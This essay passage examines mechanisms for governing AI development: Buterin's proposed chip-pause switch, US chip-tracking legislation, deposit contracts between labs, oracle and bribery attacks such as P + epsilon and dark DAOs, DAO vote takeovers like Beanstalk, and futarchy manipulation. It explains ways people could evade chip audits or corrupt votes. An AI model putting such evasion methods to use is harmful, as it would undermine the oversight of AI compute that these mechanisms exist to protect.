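In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the chip company Extropic and writes online as Beff Jezos. Verdon spoke for effective accelerationism (e/acc), which the programme notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible. A16z crypto belongs to the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, so Verdon's side had a friendly host.

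For someone who holds that view, delay is a harm. If AI would lead to cures for common diseases, a two-year pause would mean the deaths of people who would otherwise have lived. Buterin accepts part of this, and wrote in *d/acc* that the harm from delaying technological progress is hard to overstate. According to the crypto news site Coinlive, he said in the debate that reaching artificial general intelligence in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thought a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

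The debate also covered concentrated power, according to the notes to the firm's rebroadcast, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Someone can oppose a pause on these grounds without being optimistic about AI. A switch that can stop the world's AI chips would tempt people with other aims, such as a government in a trade dispute or a company that wants to hold back its competitors. New leaders of the signing bodies could change the promises about when to use it. Fear of the switch might also lead companies and armies to hoard unlocked chips, which would make the world's computing power harder to track.

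Buterin's design addresses some of these concerns. The bodies can stop everyone or no one, so they cannot use the switch to leave an ally with the only working chips unless that ally has unlocked ones. Having no switch could also concentrate power, because the winner of the AI race might end up with more of it than any signing body. Buterin also opposes relying on whoever is ahead to bring about a halt. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, December 2026) reports his criticism of Plan C, a strategy in which safety-minded laboratories would first gain a lead and then push for a worldwide halt. He expected it to breed mistrust even among those laboratories.

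The risk of abuse remains the best argument against the switch. Limiting the switch to short pauses and agreed triggers can reduce that risk, but each limit also makes it less useful in a crisis nobody foresaw.

### What governments were preparing at the end of 2026

No government had adopted the weekly signatures. The United States was close to requiring a more modest measure, a way to locate exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

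The department could check where chips are through inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. To use signals, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but it can be made to seem nearer only if someone extracts its key and answers from another machine.

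Inspections could be much easier to evade. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random. A smuggler who knew the date could have the right number of chips in place when the inspector arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. The company announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government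 audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but Congress had passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In May, the Senate had approved a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers they report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In the deterrence condition, these rewards would raise a smuggler's chance of being caught, and they require no change to the chips.

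None of these measures uses a blockchain. The guarantee processor doesn't need one either, and in Buterin's scheme only the optional proof of publication does. Unlike his plan, the American measures would help to show where a chip is without giving anyone the power to stop it. They apply to chips sent abroad, not to those in the large data centres inside the United States. Buterin objected to export controls because they are based on the assumption that "we trust our side, but not the other side". Tracking could still provide a list of chips for inspectors to visit, which they would need under a later agreement between rival states whether or not the chips had locks.

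## Can rival developers or states bind themselves with smart contracts?

Rival countries would want to know what would make the others comply before accepting locks on their chips or any other limit. The usual crypto-economic answer is a deposit in a smart contract, and a simple game-theory model gives a rough idea of how large the deposit would have to be.

Two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to hold back from a dangerous line of research or race ahead with it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, in any unit they both care about, such as billions of dollars.

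| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

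Now suppose that each laboratory locks up a deposit d, and that a laboratory that races loses it with probability q. Racing then costs qd on average, so A's payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 5 − qd | 1 − qd |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too when 3 > 5 − qd, which means qd > 2. If B races, qd > 1 is enough. Once qd exceeds 2, holding back is therefore the best choice whatever the other laboratory does. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 2 from racing alone. If q is 0.5, the deposit must exceed 4, which is more than the 3 each laboratory gets when both hold back. An honest laboratory gets its deposit back, but it needs to have the full amount in advance and can't spend it on research.

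A deposit that is too small can make the situation less predictable. With d = 3 and q = 0.5, racing alone brings 3.5 on average, which is still more than the 3 from mutual restraint, but racing against a racer brings −0.5, which is worse than holding back. Each laboratory then wants to race only if the other doesn't, so a laboratory that starts first and makes sure its rival knows can deter the rival from racing.

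False accusations also increase the required deposit. If a laboratory that holds back loses its deposit with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)d > 2. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the deposit has to exceed 5, and a laboratory that holds back loses more than 0.5 on average. The contract should probably destroy forfeited deposits, because paying them to the rival would give the rival a reason to frame the laboratory.

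An outsider can also defeat the contract by offering payments of its own. In a history of its research, the Ethereum Foundation (2016) describes how a briber can change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma by adding payments to the game. A deposit uses the same principle to discourage racing, but a government that wanted laboratory A to win could secretly promise to reimburse A for a forfeited deposit. A could then race without losing the money, and the contract would not record the promise.

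### Pledges that bind only if others join

The game starts after both laboratories have paid in, but neither wants to pay first. An assurance contract removes the risk of committing first because its pledges bind only once enough parties have made them. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

A smart contract could collect deposits until 1 June, start the agreement if both laboratories had paid, and otherwise return the money. If the deposits are large enough, a laboratory that pays in gets a payoff of 3 if its rival also pays and 1 if it doesn't, while a laboratory that refuses gets 1 either way. A laboratory therefore loses nothing by paying in except some interest on its deposit.

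Choosing a threshold becomes difficult with more participants. If an agreement among ten laboratories takes effect once eight have joined, each would prefer to be one of the two outside it, free to race while the other eight must hold back. If it needs all ten, any one of them can block it. The Paris climate agreement took effect less than a year after its adoption because it needed only 55 parties that together produced 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them never ratified it. An AI agreement might set its threshold as a share of the world's computing power, but this would require someone to count the chips.

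### Programs that read each other's code

In an older approach that needs no deposits, each laboratory delegates its decision to a computer program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. A program could follow the rule "hold back if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise race". If both laboratories submit this program, both hold back. If A submits one that always races instead, B's program will race too, and A gets 1 instead of 3. The rule is brittle because a single extra space makes two programs different. Later versions search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, so they can also cooperate with programs written differently.

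Buterin linked this idea to DAOs in his 2016 essay on cryptoeconomics and existential risk. He wrote that such agreements had largely been science fiction, but that a DAO could be an effective way for an institution to commit itself to running code with particular properties. One of his examples was a "values handshake", in which two agents with different goals agree to pursue the average of those goals.

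A smart contract can plausibly bind a DAO that only holds money, because nobody can spend the money except through the code. But code doesn't determine what a laboratory does. A laboratory has subsidiaries, researchers who may ignore instructions, and a board that can dismiss whoever signed the agreement. A state can change its laws, and its intelligence agencies may run projects unknown to most of the government. If party A's program commits A to holding back, party B learns what will happen to the funds the program controls, but not what A's staff are doing elsewhere.

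A laboratory could narrow this gap by giving the contract control over something the laboratory physically needs, such as the weekly permissions for its chips. The laboratory could still race using chips that don't need permission.

### Who tells the contract that someone raced?

The value of q depends on whether anyone notices the racing and can get the contract to act on it. A smart contract has only the data that people send it, and the difficulty of supplying it with true information about the outside world is called the oracle problem. Proofs of training do not solve this problem because they cover only declared runs.

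Prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, have a similar problem, since someone has to establish what happened before the winners get their money. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the available methods. Automatic data feeds are cheap, but they work only for facts that somebody already publishes in a standard form, such as the price of Bitcoin, so they can't be used to detect secret training runs.

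A named inspector can visit buildings, question staff and interpret vague rules. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, mentions that the Associated Press experimented with publishing US election results on Ethereum. Users who lost confidence in a source like this could switch to another without rebuilding the market. An AI agreement could name an inspector both sides accept, but anyone who managed to bribe, threaten or deceive that inspector would control the deposits.

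A committee is harder to corrupt than a single inspector. Suppose five inspectors each estimate how much electricity a data centre used, and the contract takes the median. Two liars cannot push the result outside the range of the three honest estimates. Taking the median doesn't help if all five inspectors rely on the same faulty meter.

The most decentralized method is to let anyone who stakes a certain token vote on what happened. Voters who agree with the majority earn a reward, while the others earn nothing and may lose part of their stake. The hope is that voters will tell the truth because they expect the others to. *SoK* points out that the incentive is to agree with the majority rather than to tell the truth, and that this often works because the truth is the obvious answer to converge on.

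That is reasonable when the question is who won an election, but much less so when it is what happened inside a guarded data centre. The voters have no right to enter, and they may expect one another to repeat whatever the accused laboratory has told the press. Replacing the voters with AI would not solve this. According to *SoK*, language models in a 2025 Chainlink study answered 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3 per cent accuracy. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need evidence of what happened inside the data centre.

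### A bribe that costs nothing

Even when the truth is obvious, someone may be able to bribe voters to get the result they want without ending up paying anything. The computer scientist Andrew Miller came up with this attack in January 2015, and *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) works through it.

Voters who agree with the majority earn P, and the others earn nothing. Suppose that they have to decide whether laboratory A kept its promise, and that it did not. A briber promises P + ε, where ε is a very small sum, to everyone who falsely votes "kept", but only if "broken" wins. Each voter then faces these payments:

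| | The majority votes "broken" | The majority votes "kept" |
|---|---|---|
| You vote "broken" | P | 0 |
| You vote "kept" | P + ε | P |

Voting "kept" pays better in both cases. If the voters care only about money, they all vote "kept", the false answer wins, and the briber owes nothing.

With 101 voters and a reward of $100, the briber might promise $101 to each. It would never have to pay more than $5,050, because it pays only if "broken" wins, and in that case at most 50 people voted "kept". The voters have to believe that the briber would pay. A smart contract can assure them by holding the $5,050 and checking the votes on the ledger, so the tool that was supposed to make the laboratories' promises credible also makes the bribe credible.

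To prevent bribery, votes would have to stay secret permanently, and voters would have to be unable to prove how they had voted. Hiding the votes only until the end doesn't help, because the briber pays afterwards.

Buterin considered several other defences, including one in which each round of voting decides who earns the rewards for the previous round. A briber would then have to corrupt all the later rounds too. But if the briber actually paid everyone in one distant round, voters would have a reason to cooperate with it in every round leading up to it. People also value distant rewards less, so the sum needed to overcome this defence is very large but not infinite.

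Paul Sztorc, the designer of an early prediction market system, had a simpler idea. Voters post deposits, and the losing side forfeits a larger share the closer the result is, up to the full amount in a near tie. If the 101 voters had each deposited $10,000, the briber would have to promise up to $10,101 per person and show that it could pay about $505,000 in total. The attack would still cost nothing if it worked. Buterin thought people might be comfortable assuming that no attacker was large enough to overcome such deposits. That assumption may be reasonable for a bet on a football match, but a leading AI company could easily set aside half a million dollars.

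Voters could also try to trick the briber by coordinating so that 51 per cent vote for the truth and 49 per cent for the falsehood. The truth would win, and the 49 per cent would collect the bribe. But each voter in the majority could earn more by switching to the falsehood, and if enough of them switched, the truth would lose.

*The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) describes "subjective" mechanisms, in which people outside the vote judge the result for themselves and can refuse to follow it. These mechanisms, like abandoning a corrupted ledger, are of little use if the judges are two rival states.

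In theory, the same bribe works on Bitcoin. Miners earned 25 bitcoins per block at the time, so a promise of 25.01 should have been enough to make them support an attacker's chain. Buterin noted that Bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners behave altruistically to leave an attacker unsure of success. This offers some reassurance about token votes too, but an AI agreement would put voters' honesty under much more pressure.

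### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles most of its disputed questions through UMA, a system of token votes. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, which was $750 in early 2025. If nobody challenges the answer, it stands. Otherwise UMA's token holders submit hidden votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.

Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1 per cent. Most also seem harmless. Liu and colleagues found that 54 per cent of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 ended with the verdict that someone had proposed an answer too early.

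In March 2025 the voters should have given that verdict but did not. The question was whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the price of "yes" rose from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had agreed nothing. Someone had proposed "yes" as the answer, someone else had challenged it, and the token holders had confirmed it. The countries signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

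Accounts of who swung the vote differ. A security researcher quoted by Cointelegraph claimed that one person had cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of all votes. CoinDesk's report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, named a single account with 1.3 million tokens, worth over $2 million. A quarter of the votes would not have been enough, so other holders must also have voted "yes". They may have believed "yes" was correct, or expected it to win and wanted the reward. Cointelegraph also gave a rival account, in which UMA's regular voters were trying to earn rewards and avoid slashing.

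The sums involved make a carefully planned theft less likely, though they don't rule it out. Traders had bought and sold about $7 million of shares, but this figure counts every trade, not the amount anyone could win. CoinDesk put the largest winner's gain at about $55,000 and the largest loser's loss at about $73,000. If the largest winner had also owned the $2 million of tokens, a 3 per cent fall in their price would have wiped out the profit. But an attacker could have spread its bets over several accounts.

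According to The Block, Polymarket called the affair an "unprecedented" governance attack. It admitted that the market had closed too soon but refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". Traders who had correctly bet on "no" lost their money even though anyone could look up the truth.

UMA has since raised the share of staked tokens that must agree on an answer from 50 to 65 per cent. According to its documentation, at least 5 million tokens must also be voted in total. The higher threshold makes it harder to force through a false answer but easier to block a true one, since holders of slightly more than 35 per cent can now prevent a decision. After several failed rounds, the system deletes the question. A laboratory accused of racing might be satisfied with that outcome if its contract returned the deposit when there was no verdict.

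A small group could also reach the new threshold. *SoK* reports that the top five accounts control 45.6 per cent of the votes and the top 13 control more than 65 per cent. Spreading the tokens more widely could make the voters cheaper to bribe, if the argument about miners in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* applies to them too.

### Why the stakes in AI are too high for a token vote

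According to UMA's documentation, buying 51 per cent of the tokens must cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the vote, as measured by the collateral in the contracts that rely on UMA. All UMA tokens were worth $95 million in July 2025, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, so 51 per cent of them would have cost about $48 million before the buyer's purchases drove up the price. A false verdict that gave a laboratory a year's lead could be worth many billions, but that gain would not be counted as collateral.

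UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders had a strong incentive to be honest because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. People make the same argument about Bitcoin's miners. Liu and colleagues object that the fall in the token's price is unrelated to what the attacker gained and does not compensate the victims.

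The proposed design keeps the token vote but adds an appeal process. Each disputed question needs enough stake behind it to make manipulation unprofitable. Anyone who thinks the vote went wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can slash the stakes of the voters responsible. In simulations with past Polymarket and UMA data, 99 per cent of the questions the system accepted needed rewards of no more than about $120 under the main assumptions.

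If a question is worth more than all the stake in the system, it goes directly to the reviewer. Questions about an important AI agreement would almost always exceed that limit, so the parties would simply be choosing a judge.

A judge is also better at handling unclear rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that slashing makes no sense when a question has no single right answer, and they cite a dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit". The people who write Polymarket's questions often have to explain what they meant. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications. Of those that could be matched with the records, 83 per cent came after the question had reached the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. A question such as "Did this laboratory race?" would need far more explanation than whether someone wore a suit.

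### What treaties can do that contracts cannot

Treaties can give inspectors a legal right to enter buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites, take samples and install cameras under agreements with the states concerned. A smart contract can pay inspectors, but it cannot force a laboratory to admit them. It would give the laboratory a reason to admit them if it were written to take the laboratory's deposit when no signed inspection report arrives by a certain date.

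Courts can consider what the parties intended. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a laboratory splits a larger run into two of 6 × 10²⁵ each. A smart contract that checks each run against the limit would detect no violation, but a court could decide that the two were really a single run that exceeded it.

Sanctions can continue for years and cost far more than any deposit, so a violator can't pay once and keep breaking the agreement. But governments often hesitate to impose them on an important trading partner, whereas a smart contract would collect its penalty automatically.

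Agreements also need revision. For example, a limit on computing power becomes too loose as algorithms improve. The parties to a treaty can renegotiate it. A smart contract can allow changes if everyone signs, but then any participant can block an update. A majority rule would avoid this, but it would let the majority rewrite the terms on which the others had posted their deposits. And if all the laboratories came to prefer racing, they could cancel the contract together, even if the public objected.

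States have used deposits without a blockchain. In 1981 the United States and Iran set up a tribunal in The Hague as part of settling the hostage crisis. A Dutch bank held $1 billion of Iran's money to pay successful American claimants, and Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The tribunal awarded Americans more than $2 billion, even though the two governments remained hostile. Iran stopped maintaining the minimum balance in the 1990s.

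A smart contract could have replaced the bank but not the tribunal. This would have helped if the two sides couldn't agree on a bank, but they would still have had to choose a currency. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, and China might not trust an American issuer not to freeze its deposit. Nobody can freeze ether, but its price can fall by half, so a deposit that must stay above 4 would have to start above 8.

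No AI agreement between rival developers or states appears to have used a smart contract, but there are proposals to use them in AI governance. *A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust* (Kulothungan, 2025), for example, proposes a system for AI in finance. Banks, technology companies and regulators would elect delegates to set the rules, smart contracts would check compliance, and companies would earn tokens for complying. The plan covers systems such as credit-scoring models and trading algorithms, where regulators already have power over the companies. Accredited auditors would supply much of the evidence, and a panel of neutral experts would issue binding rulings on disputes.

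## Can token votes or prediction markets decide how AI is developed?

A few companies now decide how the most capable AI models behave and when the public can use them. Token votes and prediction markets could give a larger group a say. DAOs have used token votes for years to control large sums of money, which has produced plenty of evidence about how such votes go wrong.

### Which decisions suit a vote

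Allen and colleagues sort the choices in AI development into data, modelling and evaluation. Engineers should decide how many layers a network has, because some numbers work better than others and most voters would not know which. Voters also could not usefully review the enormous amount of text used in a large model's initial training. They could contribute more to fine-tuning, a later stage that shapes the model's output on subjects such as religion or politics, where engineers have no special authority.

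Decisions about releasing a model involve both values and technical judgement. Suppose a company will release a model only if the chance of its helping someone build a biological weapon is below some limit. How much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is a question of values, and the people who bear the risk have a good claim to answer it. Testers should then judge whether the model meets the limit. A single vote on "Should we release this model?" would combine the two questions, so people who disagreed only about the test results would appear to disagree about values.

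### What happened when developers asked the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that the models use to judge their own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) explains that they sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an open-source website for public deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

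The researchers then trained a model on the constitution shaped by public input. Allen and colleagues report that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the standard constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal or better.

It is less clear how much power the public had. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organizers selected guidelines based on the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand. Four people carried out this stage, according to the list of contributions in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). *C3AI* adds that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the concern that the process amounts to majority rule, which offers little protection to a minority with unusual needs.

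OpenAI took a broader approach and paid other people to run experiments. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that 85 per cent of its participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they chose, according to the news site Rappler. People who deliberated also became more confident that the public could help guide AI. But Allen and colleagues note that the experiments ran into shifting opinions, biased selection of participants and trouble combining views on polarizing issues.

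Another of the ten projects, Inclusive.AI, used DAO mechanisms. Sharma, Potter and colleagues tested it on 114 American internet users in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024). Each participant read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and then with other people, and voted on how to improve such descriptions. The system randomly assigned participants to four groups, two using ordinary weighted voting and two using quadratic voting, which gives extra tokens less and less influence. Under each method, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while a fifth of the participants in the other held 80 per cent of them.

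All four groups ranked the options in the same order. On average, participants gave 33 to 43 per cent of their tokens to "more specific facts", 24 to 31 per cent to analysing the speakers' emotions, 15 to 22 per cent to a system for user feedback, and 8 to 14 per cent to keeping the model as it was. Sharma and colleagues write that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but these averages provide little evidence of that. The averages count each person's preferences equally, so they cannot show how much large holders would have changed the result if tokens had been counted instead. There was a clearer effect on how participants felt about the process. Those with equal tokens considered it more politically equal, and the combination of equal tokens and quadratic voting reduced worries about unexpected results the most.

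None of this required a blockchain. Inclusive.AI ran on the Optimism network, but a normal web server could have counted 114 votes. Allen and colleagues conclude that such projects have used the blockchain to run votes without exploring what else it might add, such as automatic enforcement of the result.

### How the counting rule changes the winner

Suppose a DAO has to decide whether to release a model now or delay it for more tests. An investment fund holds 900 tokens and wants to release it now. Nine other members hold 25 tokens each and want to delay.

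Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which each token counts once. The fund wins by 900 to 225.

Under quadratic voting, n votes cost n² tokens. The fund's 900 tokens buy 30 votes, while each small member's 25 tokens buy 5. The nine members together have 45 votes, so they win. But the rule is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. If the fund divides its tokens equally among three accounts, it gets 3 × √300, or about 52 votes, and wins again.

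Conviction voting rewards persistence, because a member's power grows the longer they support the same option. In a simple version, a member with x tokens has power

cₜ = x + 0.9cₜ₋₁

on day t. If the nine members have already supported a delay for 30 days when the fund casts its first vote, they lead by about 2,155 to 900. The fund overtakes them on its third day. A designer could make power grow more slowly, which would give the members longer to react, but it would also make the DAO slower to change its mind when it had good reason to.

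Delegation lets people who don't want to vote lend their voting power to someone else. Suppose inactive holders of 1,000 more tokens have all delegated to one safety researcher. If she votes for a delay under the token-weighted rule, her vote alone decides the question, and the delay wins by 1,225 to 900.

| Rule | Release | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-weighted | 900 | 225 | release |
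| Quadratic | 30 | 45 | delay |
| Quadratic, fund uses three accounts | 52 | 45 | release |
| Conviction, fund's first day | 900 | 2,155 | delay |
| Conviction, fund's third day | 2,439 | 2,173 | release |
| Token-weighted, with 1,000 delegated tokens | 900 | 1,225 | delay |

Nobody in the example changed their opinion about the model. Whoever chooses the rule may therefore have more influence than most of the voters.

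### Who votes in real DAOs

Power in large DAOs is highly concentrated. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with some of the largest treasuries on Ethereum. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six of the 48 require holders to register before voting, and in those DAOs, on average, only 21 per cent of circulating tokens were registered.

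Apathy is only part of the explanation. Many people keep their tokens on exchanges or in lending contracts, where they usually can't vote with them. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote in the DAO Uniswap. A public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average turnout of 6.3 per cent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. It also cites a study in which turnout had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent in the latest votes. The comparison makes corporations look somewhat more participatory than they are, because large investment funds cast many of the votes on behalf of small savers. *Slaying the Dragon* also cites an analysis of 872 DAOs that found that in 7.54 per cent of them, the founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide everything themselves.

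Delegation raises participation but can concentrate power further. Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest delegates at Gitcoin, a DAO that funds open-source software, had a share of the vote 19.5 percentage points higher than the ten largest direct voters had. The difference was negligible in about 40 per cent of the DAOs with delegation.

Most proposals also pass. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found approval rates above 90 per cent in most of the DAOs it studied on the Internet Computer blockchain. That could mean that members trust each other or that a few people control the vote. How the options are presented may also matter. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that votes were associated with which option the proposal's author had chosen, each option's stance and its position on the list.

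Participation in token votes would probably be even lower for decisions about AI. A question about safety tests takes more effort to understand than one about trading fees, and a person with a few tokens has almost no chance of changing the result.

### How to take over a vote

The theft from Beanstalk in April 2022 showed that an attacker may need to own very little. Beanstalk issued a token meant to be worth one dollar, and its members could pass an emergency proposal after 24 hours with two thirds of the vote. The attacker submitted one proposal to transfer the project's funds and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine, then waited a day.

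The attacker then took out about $1 billion in flash loans. A flash loan lasts for a single transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay it by the end, the ledger reverses the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk, received more than two thirds of the voting power, passed the proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

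Token-weighted voting relies on people with a large stake wanting the project to succeed. Beanstalk's attacker held a majority for a few seconds and had nothing to lose afterwards. One fix is to count only the tokens each member held before the vote began. Ballandies and colleagues describe another fix, time-weighted voting, which gives tokens more weight the longer people have held them.

An attacker can also buy tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attacker bought enough tokens on the open market to steal the treasury. Buying only the votes may be cheaper, since small holders, like small miners, have little to lose by selling.

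A smart contract can buy votes, as in the P + epsilon attack, but everyone can see the offer. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels described a hidden vote-buying scheme they called a dark DAO. Each seller hands control of their private key to a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The program lets the seller use the tokens normally but signs votes only as the buyer instructs, and it pays the seller automatically. An attestation from the processor assures the buyer that the seller has no other copy of the key.

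Outsiders would see only ordinary votes from accounts with no apparent connection. The sellers might not know how large the pool was or who was buying. A company that wanted to weaken a release rule could use such a pool and leave the other members thinking they had lost the argument fairly.

### What the defences cost

A delay between the vote and its execution gives members time to react, provided somebody is paying attention. Few members of Indexed Finance were voting, and it almost lost its treasury to a malicious proposal before a prominent member raised the alarm and others voted against it at the last minute. Beanstalk's one-day wait did not help because nobody acted on the dangerous proposal, although it was public. A longer delay would make an attack harder, but if an AI DAO had to wait two weeks before withdrawing a dangerous model, people would be exposed to it for those two weeks.

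Locking up voters' tokens deters people who plan to buy a majority, loot the treasury and sell. Pahari and colleagues found no such attacks on DAOs that require locking. But some DAOs give the most voting power to people who lock their tokens longest, for up to four years, and many holders let an intermediary lock their tokens for them, which gives the intermediary the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve, a large exchange, and another has 65 per cent in Balancer, a similar exchange.

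Many DAOs have a security council, a small group that can overturn a suspicious vote. A council that can veto but not spend seems a reasonable compromise, and it resembles the curators Buterin recommended in 2016. But the community then governs only as long as the council agrees. If such a council oversaw AI development, governments and companies would concentrate their lobbying on its members.

Secret ballots would hinder ordinary bribery, but they are difficult to combine with token-weighted voting. In the example above, a published total of 900 tokens for release would reveal how the fund had voted, since nobody else had that many. Allen and colleagues warn that careless adaptations of existing secret-ballot systems expose voters in similar ways. Secrecy also prevents people from checking how their delegates voted, and it doesn't stop a dark DAO that already controls the seller's key.

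Giving one vote to each person would remove the advantage of wealth and make quadratic voting safer, but it requires proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The best-known project is World, formerly Worldcoin. Its Orb device photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code, which the system compares with earlier codes to check that the person has not registered before. The person can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are registered without revealing which entry is theirs.

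The proof protects people's privacy when they vote, but they first have to let a private organization scan their eyes. Authorities in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, have ordered World to stop collecting this data, at least temporarily. People can also rent out a verified account or sell their vote, so a dark DAO could still recruit them. Sam Altman, who co-founded World, also heads OpenAI. If ChatGPT's users voted with World accounts on how it should behave, he would have influence over both ChatGPT and the list of eligible voters.

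Ordinary identity checks raise fewer technical problems but discourage participation. Goldfinch, a lending project, requires voters to verify their identity, and only 0.43 per cent of its tokens were registered.

### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a system called futarchy, in which citizens vote only on what they want to achieve. Traders then bet on which policy would achieve it, and the government adopts the policy with the better price. People who know something useful can make money by trading on it, and their trades move the price, which shares their knowledge with others.

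Suppose that voters want a developer to decide whether to release a model now or test it for another six months. They agree on a score from 0 to 100, which auditors will assign two years later by weighing the model's benefits against the harm from accidents and misuse. Two markets open:

- A "release" share pays one cent per point of the score if the developer releases the model now.
- A "delay" share pays one cent per point if the developer delays.

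After a month of trading, release shares cost 62 cents and delay shares cost 68, so the developer delays. The release market is now void, and everyone who traded in it gets their money back. Two years later the auditors announce a score of 71, and each delay share pays 71 cents.

Prediction markets have a good record in some fields. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic project, missed election results by an average of 1.33 percentage points on the eve of the vote. The markets also beat polls when the election was more than 100 days away. But elections are a favourable case because they attract many informed traders and soon produce an undisputed answer.

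Markets do not remove the need for politics either. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people may determine the details of a market, and therefore the values it serves. In the example, someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a serious cyberattack.

### How the prices could mislead

The refunds that make futarchy possible also make it easier to manipulate. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets an informed trader with no stake in the outcome can profit by causing a worse choice. Suppose the true expected scores are 60 for release and 70 for delay. Delay shares already cost 70 cents, so the trader can't profit from buying them, but release shares cost only 20 cents. The trader buys release shares until their price reaches 60 cents, then sells delay shares until their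 price falls to 59. The developer releases the model. The trader gets a refund on the delay shares and keeps a large profit on the release shares, although a delay would have been better.

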